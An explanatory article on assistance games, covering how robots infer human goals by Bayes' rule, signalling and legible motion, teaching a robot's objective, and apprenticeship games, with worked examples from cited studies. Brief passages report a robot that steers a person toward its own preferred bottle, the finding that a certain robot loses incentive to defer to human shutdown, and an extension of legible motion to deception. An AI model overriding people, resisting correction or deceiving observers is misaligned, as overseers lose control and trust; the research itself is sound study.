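# How robots that are unsure what people want signal, ask and teach

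## Who knows what, and why either side would signal

Suppose a robot is helping a person make a meal. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but has not said which. The robot could wait until the answer is obvious, guess, ask, or watch what the person reaches for first. The person, knowing that the robot is watching, could reach for something that reveals the choice. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence model situations like this as assistance games, in which a person and a robot earn the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The robot can also be software, such as an assistant that edits code or books travel and starts out not knowing what its user wants.

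The kitchen example comes from Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and the soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they end up with the recipe the person wanted, and 0 otherwise.

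### Reading a choice as evidence

A reward is a number that scores what happens, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The recipe the person wants is the objective, written θ. Since the robot does not know θ, it carries a belief, which is a probability for each possible objective. Say it starts at one half for each recipe. When the person does something, the robot revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

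new belief in θ ∝ (probability that a person with objective θ would do this) × (old belief in θ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the robot then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person reaches at random for one of the units the recipe needs. Someone making the sandwich would then start with bread two times in three, and someone making the soup one time in four. The robot initially gives each recipe a probability of ½. If the person starts with bread, the sandwich gets ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ and the soup gets ½ × ¼ = ⅛. After scaling, the robot's belief in the sandwich is 8/11, or about 73%. If the person starts with meat instead, that belief is 4/7, or about 57%. If the person starts with tomatoes, the robot can be certain they are making the soup, because the sandwich has no tomatoes.

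A person who wants the sandwich needs both bread and meat. The order doesn't change the sandwich, but it does change what the robot believes the person wants. That gives the person a reason to start with bread.

Reaching at random for a needed unit is a crude model of anybody. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(a; θ))

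Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β sets how reliably they choose. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 88% of the time when β is 2 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. When β is near zero, the choice is nearly random. In the limit as β grows, the person always picks a best action, at random if several tie. Mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is, which is sensible for a model of human error. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, trace the model to work on choice by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1973.

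Treating people as rational apart from random noise is still a simplification made for convenience. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews evidence, gathered by psychologists since the 1970s, that people depart from rational choice in systematic ways. A noise parameter can account for random slips but not for a bias that pushes the same way every time, and a robot that mistakes such a bias for a preference will learn the wrong objective.

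### The model in which the robot only watches

The older way to learn a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns high reward under a given reward function. Malik and colleagues point out that IRL assumes the robot is a passive observer and the person acts like an expert working alone, without considering that the robot has to learn from them.

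Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of making coffee to show what is missing from a model in which the person performs the task and the robot only watches. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A helpful person would stop to show where the backup supplies are and what to do about a pot left too long on the heat. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making coffee itself and get it wrong.

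### The assistance game

The same paper gave the assistance game its first name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and the definition that later work builds on. The game has these parts:

| Part | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ | The actions open to the person and to the robot | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or nothing |
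| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Each new unit joins the count |
| Θ | The set of possible objectives θ | Sandwich, soup |
| *R* | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the right recipe, 0 otherwise |
| *P*₀ | The prior: a probability distribution over starting states and objectives | An empty counter, with each recipe equally likely |
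| γ | The discount, between 0 and 1 | How much less a later meal counts |

A random draw from *P*₀ fixes the starting state and θ. Both players know *P*₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and the state changes while θ stays fixed. The robot's policy takes in past states and actions but not past rewards, so the robot can't use rewards to learn the objective. Both players aim to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γ to the power *t*. If γ is 0.9, a meal with a reward of 1 counts as 0.73 at step 3 and 0.53 at step 6, which gives the person a reason to want the robot informed early.

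Later papers change the order of moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person moves first and the robot responds. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), the robot moves first and the person sees its move before choosing. The order matters because a robot that moves second can act on the person's signal within the same step, while one that moves at the same time as the person has to wait for the next.

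We can see where signalling comes from by letting the players adjust to each other one at a time. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward, given the other player's policy. A literal person pursues the recipe as if alone, so they may start a sandwich with either bread or meat. The best response to this person is a literal robot, which updates its belief as in the calculations above. (This is IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that many IRL algorithms amount to a best response to an expert acting alone.) If the robot's policy then stays fixed while the person responds to it, the person should start with bread for a sandwich and with tomatoes for soup. The person has become pedagogic, choosing actions partly to inform the robot. This changes the robot's best response. It should now be certain that bread means a sandwich, since anyone making soup would have started with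 tomatoes. A robot that interprets actions as chosen to inform it is a pragmatic robot.

This last pair always makes the right meal if it has enough time to finish. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so game theorists call the pair an equilibrium. But if the person is literal and begins the soup with bread, the pragmatic robot will be certain of the wrong meal, while the literal robot would still have given soup a 27% probability.

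The Boltzmann formula covers both literal and pedagogic people, but Q differs between them. For a literal person, Q counts what the action achieves if they carry on alone; for a pedagogic person, it also counts what the robot will do after seeing the action. Ho and Griffiths give an example of the same reasoning between people. Someone who wants to teach "even numbers" by examples could offer 2, 2, 2, which is correct but nearly useless, or 2, 4, 6. A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can conclude more from 2, 4, 6 than the numbers alone support.

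The game's definition doesn't mention teaching or learning, but the shared reward alone gives the person an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as a key property. In earlier work on optimal teaching, the learner's progress was itself the goal. In an assistance game, as Fisac and colleagues stress, the person informs the robot only as far as this makes it a better helper. If a sandwich needs only one more slice and the person is holding it, they have no reason to inform the robot. The more informative action often brings less immediate reward, so the person must weigh immediate reward against how much the robot would learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through such a case with paperclips and staples. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model of 2014, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) counts alongside CIRL as an origin of assistance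 games, gives the person no incentive to teach because it treats them as part of the robot's environment rather than as a player.

A game can have several equilibria. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The natural convention, or pairing of buttons with objects, is blue for blue and red for red, but the reverse works just as well if both players use it. There are also bad equilibria, in which the robot ignores the buttons, so the person has no reason to press them carefully, and the robot is right to ignore careless presses. An optimal pair of policies is an equilibrium with the highest shared reward, but two players who have never met may not reach one, or may each play their part of a different one.

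Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how the person and the robot might learn through practice to agree on what actions mean. The two play many rounds, and the person's preference can change from round to round. Unlike in the original game, the robot sees its reward each round. In the long run, their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Agreeing on what actions mean is therefore hard even when the person and the robot have no conflict of interest.

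The model also makes two strong assumptions, that the person has an objective and that they know what it is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) relaxes the second assumption and lets the person learn by trial what they like. In its simulations, a robot with the right model of the person's learning improved results for all four imperfect learning rules, but a robot that treated the learner as a slightly noisy expert could do worse than no robot. Signalling seems to have the same problem, because people can't signal a preference they haven't discovered yet. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the first assumption. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then there is no true utility function for the robot to estimate, and being uncertain about which function the person has doesn't help. This objection matters little for a choice between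 soup and a sandwich, but much more for an assistant that is supposed to serve somebody's whole life. The games that researchers have solved are far closer to the meal choice.

### When the objective is certain

A fixed-objective robot treats its given reward function as certainly correct, so its belief is 1 on the sandwich and 0 on the soup. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the likelihood of the person's action and then rescales, which leaves the soup at 0 and the sandwich at 1 whatever the person does. Even if the person keeps chopping tomatoes, the robot will interpret this as an unusual way of making a sandwich.

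Asking also becomes less useful as the robot grows more certain. Suppose the robot must commit to one recipe now, scoring 1 for the right one and 0 for a wrong one, which spoils the meal. At even odds, a guess earns 0.5 on average and a truthful answer would raise that to 1, so a question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is below 0.5. After the person has reached for bread and the belief stands at 8/11, an answer adds only 3/11, about 0.27. At certainty it adds nothing, so any penalty makes asking a loss. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds an assistant that makes this comparison. The assistant subtracts one penalty for asking and another for the person's effort in answering. When it values acting without asking, it includes the value of any correction the person might make afterwards, so sometimes the better way to find out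 what the person wants is to act and let them object.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that can wait for a person's permission before acting. It finds that if the person is rational, the robot's incentive to leave the decision to them shrinks to zero as it becomes certain what they want.

Uncertainty alone is not enough, however. The same paper restates the standard result that an agent that can never learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible functions were the true one. A robot that thought the two recipes equally likely and had its cameras off would prepare the meat, which both recipes need, and later guess between them. Uncertainty makes a difference when the robot can treat the person's behaviour as evidence about the objective.

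A robot with a fixed objective has no reason to ask what the person wants, and the person has no reason to teach it, because its belief about the objective won't change. It can still have other reasons to communicate. A robot that is certain the person wants a sandwich may need to ask where the bread is or get help with a jar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with exactly the right utility function may choose disastrously because it lacks a fact the person has. If the robot's objective is wrong and the person wants soup, it also has a use for messages that steer them away from soup.

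### A player can signal only private information

A player can signal only private information, which is what that player knows and the other does not. Emmons and colleagues define the robot as having no private information if some function of the person's observations would always reproduce the robot's own. This condition holds in the basic assistance game, because both players see the state and each other's actions, and both know the prior. The only private information is the objective, which the person knows. This is also what lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a planning problem for a single agent. So the person signals, and the robot can only ask, either in words or with an action that draws a reaction that reveals something about the objective.

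A person's private information produces a signal only if their behaviour varies with it. An action that is equally likely under every objective doesn't change the robot's belief. The information also has to bear on something the robot will do. For example, whether the sandwich is for the person or for a guest makes no difference to a robot slicing bread.

Economists have long studied signalling between parties whose interests differ, where the receiver must consider whether the sender is lying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the assistance game as a signalling game, with the main difference that the receiver aims to maximise the sender's utility, so the sender has no motive to lie. The receiver may still misunderstand the signal, and a signal that is also an action in the kitchen can set back the task.

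The robot has reason to signal when the basic game's assumptions fail and it knows something the person doesn't. This can be a fact about the world or something about the robot's own abilities. Emmons and colleagues mention a robot that knows a door is locked. If it visibly tries the handle, it doesn't change the door, but it shows the person that the door is locked. In Fisac and colleagues' version of the kitchen, only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, and a person who didn't know this would plan the soup badly.

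The robot's current guess about what the person wants can also be hidden from the person. In the basic game, the person can compute this guess from the shared prior and everything that has happened since, but real people can't. Fisac and colleagues suppose that the person infers it from how the robot behaves, and they treat errors in that inference as noise in the person's choices. When even this is too much to expect, a robot can show its guess early, for example by laying out two slices of bread before touching anything else, so that the person can correct it while that is still easy.

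Uncertainty about the objective explains why a robot would ask what the person wants, or show its guess and invite correction. In the door handle example, the robot doesn't need to be uncertain to have a reason to signal. Even if it already knows the recipe, it has just as good a reason to let the person know that the pantry is locked.

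## Reaching for a cup and clearing a table: robots that show intentions and abilities

A robot arm reaching for one of two cups has private information of its own, because the person watching doesn't know which cup is the target. If the cups are close together, the straight paths to them look much alike, and the person can't tell which one the robot is reaching for until its hand has nearly arrived.

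*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The word "legible" comes from handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, which is predictable, but write a note more carefully if someone else has to read it.

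### Why a legible path bends

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the theory in full. They assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, and they represent efficiency by a cost C for each path. In most of their examples C adds up the squared speed along the path, which makes a straight line the cheapest way to a goal. Predictability is then

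predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

so the cheapest path is also the most predictable.

For legibility, the observer has to reason backwards from part of a path to a goal. The model is Boltzmann rationality with the roles exchanged: the person assumes that the robot takes cheaper paths with exponentially higher probability. If the hand started at S and has reached Q, Bayes' rule and an approximation give

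P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G)) · P(G)

Here P(G) is the observer's prior for goal G, and V(x, G) is the lowest cost of getting from x to G. The exponent measures how much cheaper the goal has become to reach since the hand set off. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

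The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so that early moments count most.

Suppose that two cups stand 60 cm apart, each 50 cm from the robot's hand, and that cost is path length in units of 10 cm. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. If the hand moves 10 cm straight towards it, the hand is then 40 cm from that cup and about 48 cm from the other, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 69%. If the hand moves 10 cm sideways to the right, it is then 45 cm from the right-hand cup and 57 cm from the other, and the probability is 77%. The sideways move makes less progress towards the right-hand cup, but it makes the left-hand cup a less likely target. The most legible path therefore swings out to the right before it comes in. Animators have long exaggerated movement for the same reason, but Dragan and Srinivasa didn't program exaggeration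 into the robot, which moved this way as a result of maximizing the score.

The bend grows as the objects get closer together. If three objects are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend either way would suggest a neighbour. A legible path may pass unexpectedly close to an obstacle if passing on that side distinguishes the goals.

With two goals and the squared-speed cost, pushing the path further out always raises the score, so the formula sets no limit on how far out the path can go. But if the path is strange enough, real observers stop comparing the two cups and start to wonder if the robot is broken. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore cap the path's cost, a limit they call a trust region.

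### What observers inferred

To test the two scores, Dragan and Srinivasa filmed or simulated three characters reaching for one of two nearby objects. The characters were a dot, a two-armed mobile robot named HERB, and a human whose head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't use gaze to guess the goal. Each character had one path with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. The researchers recruited 432 people online. Some drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. The others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more for a correct answer if they gave it early.

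Legible paths scored 6.75 on average in the stopping task, predictable paths scored 5.73, and random guessing would have scored about 2.5. In the rating task, predictable paths matched expectations better by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation. For HERB, people didn't find the "predictable" path any more predictable than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and each imagined a different path. One thought the hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The theory depends on the cost function the observer has in mind, and observers may not share one for an unfamiliar robot.

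The second study compared the straight path with paths made under six ceilings, doubling from 10 to 320, and used answers from 297 people. Every ceiling from 20 upwards made the dot's path significantly more legible than the straight one, with the best average at 40. The effect was larger than in the first study, accounting for about 20% of the variation. The researchers had expected scores to drop at the highest ceilings, but the scores didn't drop, because most people stopped those videos almost at once. So the researchers showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked them to guess where the dot was heading. Confidence and accuracy were higher at a ceiling of 40 than for the straight path or at 320. People who saw the 320 path were also much more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither object.

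In all these studies the robot's goal is fixed. The value of grasping the cup doesn't depend on what the observer believes, so a robot that optimized only for the grasp would go straight to the cup. The robot bends its path because its designers gave it legibility as a separate aim. They could just as well have made it aim to mislead, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the formalism to deception. The thesis also goes beyond videos to a physical task that a person and a robot did together, where predictable and legible motion improved performance and people's trust and comfort.

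When legibility is a separate aim, someone has to decide how much efficiency to give up for it. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply the idea to plans made of discrete steps. They find that legible plans are generally less efficient, that planning problems differ in how much legibility they allow, and that the planner needs an extra term to balance legibility and efficiency.

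### When the robot may have the wrong cup

In an assistance game, the shared reward can set that balance. Consider a constructed example, with numbers chosen for simple arithmetic and not taken from any study. A person wants one of two cups, and the robot's guess about which one is wrong with probability q. Delivering the right cup gives a shared reward of 1, and delivering the wrong one gives 0. If the robot takes the direct path, the person sees its guess too late to correct it. A curved path reduces the reward by 0.1 but shows the guess in time for a correction, which reduces the reward by another 0.05 if the person has to make it.

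- Direct path: 1 − q
- Curved path: 1 − 0.1 − 0.05q = 0.9 − 0.05q

The curved path is better when 0.95q is more than 0.1, or when q exceeds about 0.105. At q = 0.3, the direct path is worth 0.70 and the curved path 0.885. At q = 0, the direct path is worth 1 and the curved path 0.9. The robot takes the curved path when its guess is doubtful enough and the person can correct it, even though no designer has told it to be legible.

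A fixed-objective robot acts as if q = 0, whatever its real error rate. If it picks the wrong cup three times in ten, it still takes the direct path every time and earns 0.70 on average. A designer could add a legibility bonus to make its path curve, but the path would then also curve when there was nothing to correct.

The example generously assumes that the person always catches a mistake on the curved path and never on the direct one. Suppose they catch it with probability c on the curved path and d on the direct one, with the same penalty of 0.05 for a correction. The curve then gains 0.95q(c − d) and still loses 0.1. With q = 0.3, the curve is worthwhile only if it makes the person at least 35 percentage points more likely to catch a mistake.

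*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that legible motion led people to correct a robot earlier or to judge better when to correct it. In the study, 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and they could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they saw fit. The arm headed for the right hole in either 25% or 75% of trials, and its motion was legible, direct or deliberately misleading.

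The arm's track record mattered more. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections when the arm was usually wrong and 3% when it was usually right, which the researchers suggest is because people hold a competent robot to a higher standard. With only ten people for each combination of track record and motion, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from legibility. Still, people caught most mistakes with both legible and direct motion, even though they typically stepped in after the arm had covered between 84% and 96% of its path. If a late correction works that well, d is already close to 1 and a curve adds little. A curve helps more where a late correction is impossible or much worse than an early one.

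*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies robots that meet people in a hallway, where a pedestrian may care less about where the robot is going than about which side it will pass on. According to the title, the effect of legible motion depends on which of these the motion shows and on whether the person is distracted.

The closest working system to the cup example comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot infers from the steering which object they want and helps to move the arm there. Ordinary assistance takes the shortest path to the robot's best guess, so when two objects lie in the same direction the person can't tell which one the robot has in mind. Liu and colleagues have the robot choose the action a that maximizes

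λ · [log P(a | θ*) − log P(a | θ′)] + Q(a)

Here θ* is the robot's best guess, and P(a | θ) is the Boltzmann probability that a person with objective θ would make this movement. The alternative θ′ is the other goal that makes the movement most likely. Q rewards getting closer to the guessed object, and λ sets the weight on legibility.

Twenty people tried this in a two-dimensional simulation with two objects close together, which paused halfway through each trial for questions. With λ at 0, they felt that the robot had understood them in 38% of trials, and they correctly named the object it had inferred in 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With λ at 5, both figures were 96%. Raising λ to 10 brought both to 99%, but some people then found the robot too assertive. Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their effort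 on the joystick by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

The robot here really is uncertain about the person's objective, but its designers still chose λ by hand. Its legible movements have the most influence when it is confident and the hand is near the object, whereas the cup robot curves when it is unsure. As this robot becomes more than 60% confident and the hand nears the object, the person's share of control falls from 60% towards 20%. The two robots differ because the cup example counts only the benefit of mistakes that the person corrects, while Liu and colleagues wanted people to see that the robot had understood and to let go of the joystick. They didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they warn that legible, forceful assistance could then make the mistake harder to ignore.

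### Failing on purpose to clear a table

A robot can also have good reason to show what it can do, even when it is certain about the objective. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) study a person and a robot who clear the same table several times. The person can put two cups into a blue bin, and the robot can put two bottles into a red one. At first, the person doesn't know about two of the robot's limits. The robot doesn't know where a nearby green bin is, so when it reaches for the closer bottle, it may push the green bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table. The robot also can't lift the farther bottle when that bottle is full of water.

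The person could move a bin out of the way and empty the bottle, but sees no need to. The reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round:

| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

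The robot moves first by choosing a row. The person then chooses the best column according to their own version of the table, which may be wrong. At the start they only clear the cups, whatever the robot does. When the robot plays a row, the person learns the true rewards in that row with probability α and learns nothing about the other rows. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this partial adaptation. Someone who has seen the blue bin fall will move a bin next time, but still doesn't know about the heavy bottle.

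The robot must choose between the best action given what the person now believes and an action that would correct the belief. Nikolaidis and colleagues set α at 0.9 and the number of rounds at three. If the robot tries for both bottles every time, its expected reward is 0 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. Picking up the closer bottle every time gives 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78, and doing nothing gives 6. The best policy is therefore to try for both bottles and fail in the first round, so that the person sees the problem. With only two rounds, the same policy would earn 3.6, less than the 4 the robot would earn by doing nothing.

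Working out the best policy is harder in general. If the robot can't observe whether the person has learned, it has to track three possibilities for each of its actions: the person hasn't seen it, may have learned from it, or has definitely learned from it. With m actions, that makes 3^m combinations, and the computing time grows exponentially.

If the robot can observe whether the person has learned a row, for instance by asking, the best policy is easy to compute. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that once the person has learned some row, the best policy is to play the best learned row until the end. A lesson is useful only in the rounds that remain, so teaching a better row is more worthwhile earlier in the game. If it were worthwhile late, the best policy would already have tried it. Computing the policy then takes a number of steps proportional to m times the number of rounds.

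Sixty people from a university campus played three rounds each. Half worked with a robot that used the partial model, and the other half with a robot that assumed complete adaptation, meaning that a person who learns anything from a round learns the whole table. The second robot picks up the closer bottle first, because it expects to teach the same lesson without scoring 0. It predicts a total of 8.56, but the expected total is only 4.6 if people learn one row at a time.

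Teams with the partial model earned 42% more than teams with the complete model when the robot couldn't observe learning, and 52% more when it could. In the group whose robot assumed complete adaptation and couldn't observe learning, six of the ten people left the bottle full in the second round, as the partial model predicts. In the group whose robot used the partial model, 73% of people had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, fewer than the 90% the model predicted, and all of them had by the third.

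These percentages compare two robots that both reveal something, but one picks a better lesson. The experiment did not include a robot that never revealed its limits or one that simply told people about them. After a failed lift, the experimenter also passed on the error message about the motors and briefly explained it, so people learned from more than the arm's movements. In simulations with randomly generated tasks, the partial model's advantage shrank over very many rounds, because people eventually learned the truth from either robot.

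In this game, the robot is certain of the reward and the person does the learning. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that this reverses the roles in the original assistance game. The robot's certainty does no harm here because it is hard to disagree about how many objects are in a bin.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who steers a robot arm towards the left-hand bottle while the robot's reward function favours the right-hand one. The robot first moves straight ahead to see how the person reacts. If they give way, it guides them to the right-hand bottle, and if they insist, it follows them to keep their trust. In the experiments, a robot that always ignored the person performed best, but only because performance was defined as reaching the robot's preferred bottle. People trusted it less. The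 robot that sometimes follows the person treats resistance as evidence of how adaptable they are, and never as evidence that the left-hand bottle might be the better choice. A robot that was uncertain about the objective would have to consider both possibilities.

### Teaching people what a robot optimizes

A robot may also need to show people its objective so that they can anticipate what it will do. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) study a simulated self-driving car whose fixed reward function weighs factors such as distance from other cars, acceleration and progress towards its goal. A passenger who doesn't know these weights might be frightened when the car brakes hard to merge behind another vehicle. Watching the car cruise along an empty road wouldn't help them learn the weights, because cautious and aggressive cars drive the same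 way there.

The method reverses the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so the person infers the objective θ and the car chooses which behaviour to show. The car searches 21,216 traffic scenes for a short sequence that would bring the person's belief as close as possible to the true weights. It drives optimally in every scene and conveys its objective by choosing scenes where its ordinary driving is informative, whereas the legible arm distorts its motion.

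An ideal observer would need only one example, because it would rule out every θ for which the path shown wasn't exactly optimal, and every other set of weights would have given a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tested several approximate models on 191 people, who watched the examples and then had to pick out the car's path in six new scenes. In the best model, people rule out a θ only if its path would have looked clearly different from the one they saw. Examples chosen with this model worked significantly better than those chosen with the ideal-observer model, but in a follow-up study they did not work significantly better than eight randomly chosen scenes.

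The researchers then noticed that people who saw the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, concluded that it always merged in front. These people did worse on merging scenes than people who had seen no merging. When Huang and colleagues added examples so that each type of manoeuvre appeared, their method beat random scenes, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple tests). Covering every manoeuvre with randomly chosen examples wasn't enough. People seem to learn the car's habits directly as well as infer its objective, and a model that includes only the inference chooses misleading examples.

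The table-clearing robot teaches only as much as helps raise the joint score. Helping the observer understand is a goal in itself for Huang's car, as it is for the legible arm, and the car's designers set aside a training phase for it. The lessons can show a passenger that the car's priorities are wrong, but the car can't learn this from the passenger.

### Legible leaders and escaping prey

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) uses pairs of artificial agents to test whether a team finishes its work sooner when the follower understands the leader sooner. The leader has an ordered list of targets, and the follower has to infer the current target from how the leader moves. An ordinary leader maximizes the reward for the task, while a legible leader is rewarded for moves that fit its current target better than they fit the others.

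In the first task, the two agents must meet at each of six food items to pick it up. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20. Followers of a legible leader identified the target sooner on every grid, and the difference was significant on all but the smallest. On the larger grids, they saved 8 to 17 steps per item. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grids and in about the same time on the other two. The follower wasted less time walking towards the wrong food, which made up for the leader's detours.

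In the second task, two hunters have to catch seven prey that run away from them. On a 10 × 10 grid, the legible leader helped again, and the team needed about 90 steps instead of 113. On a 15 × 15 grid, the follower still identified the next prey sooner, but the team took about 135 steps with either leader. On a 20 × 20 grid, the follower no longer identified the prey sooner, and both teams needed about 315 steps.

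Unlike food, prey move while the leader is making its intentions clear. Faria and colleagues think that on large grids a direct leader gives the prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for its intentions being harder to read. They propose a leader that signals while the prey are spread out and heads straight for its target once they start to cluster.

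## Paperclips and staples: teaching by a second-best choice

Many robots learn through apprenticeship learning, in which a person demonstrates a task and then leaves the robot to do it alone. Many of these methods share IRL's assumption that the demonstrator is an expert acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat apprenticeship learning as an apprenticeship game, an assistance game with two phases. The person and the robot take turns in the learning phase, and the robot acts without the person in the deployment phase. The reward from both phases counts, so the person has to consider both what a demonstration produces and what it leads the robot to do later.

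The example has one action in each phase. A person and a robot are making paperclips and staples. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot sees what the person made and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

### Taking the choice at face value

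A literal person considers only the value of their own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is. So they make two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above, and in both cases one of each is second best. At exactly 0.5 all three options tie, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the person make one of each.

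If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. On average, 90 staples would be worth 67.5, 50 of each would be worth 50, and 90 paperclips would be worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Fifty of each is then worth 50 and 90 of either kind only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

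These calculations use only the mean of the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is enough in the deployment phase of any apprenticeship game. The robot can't learn anything more by then, so it should act as if the mean θ were the true one. This works because the value of a policy is linear in the rewards, which *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses as a step in a proof. Averaging a policy's value over all the reward functions the robot thinks possible gives the same number as averaging the reward functions first and valuing the policy once. The policy that is best for the average reward function therefore has the highest average value.

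### The person's reply

Now suppose the person knows how the robot will respond. Each choice leads to a different total:

| Person makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. It is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. The pedagogic person makes one of each whenever θ is between these two values, while the literal person does so only at a single value of θ.

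A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If they make two staples, worth 1.02, the robot then makes 90 staples and the total value is 46.92. If they make one paperclip and one staple, they get 0.02 less at first, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

The robot has no reason to change its response. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even clearer choice. One of each means that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, so 50 of each is still best. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. A literal robot, which doesn't know it is being taught, would do just as well here. It wrongly takes one of each to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, but only the mean affects its choice, and the mean is 0.5 either way.

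The person doesn't tell the robot everything it could use, though. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, a slightly wider band. At θ = 0.445, the robot's output would be worth 0.05 more if it made 50 of each instead of 90 staples. But to signal this, the person would have to make one of each and lose 0.11, so they make two staples. In a Tetris game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, though, the person can signal the goal without losing anything.

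### How much the teaching adds

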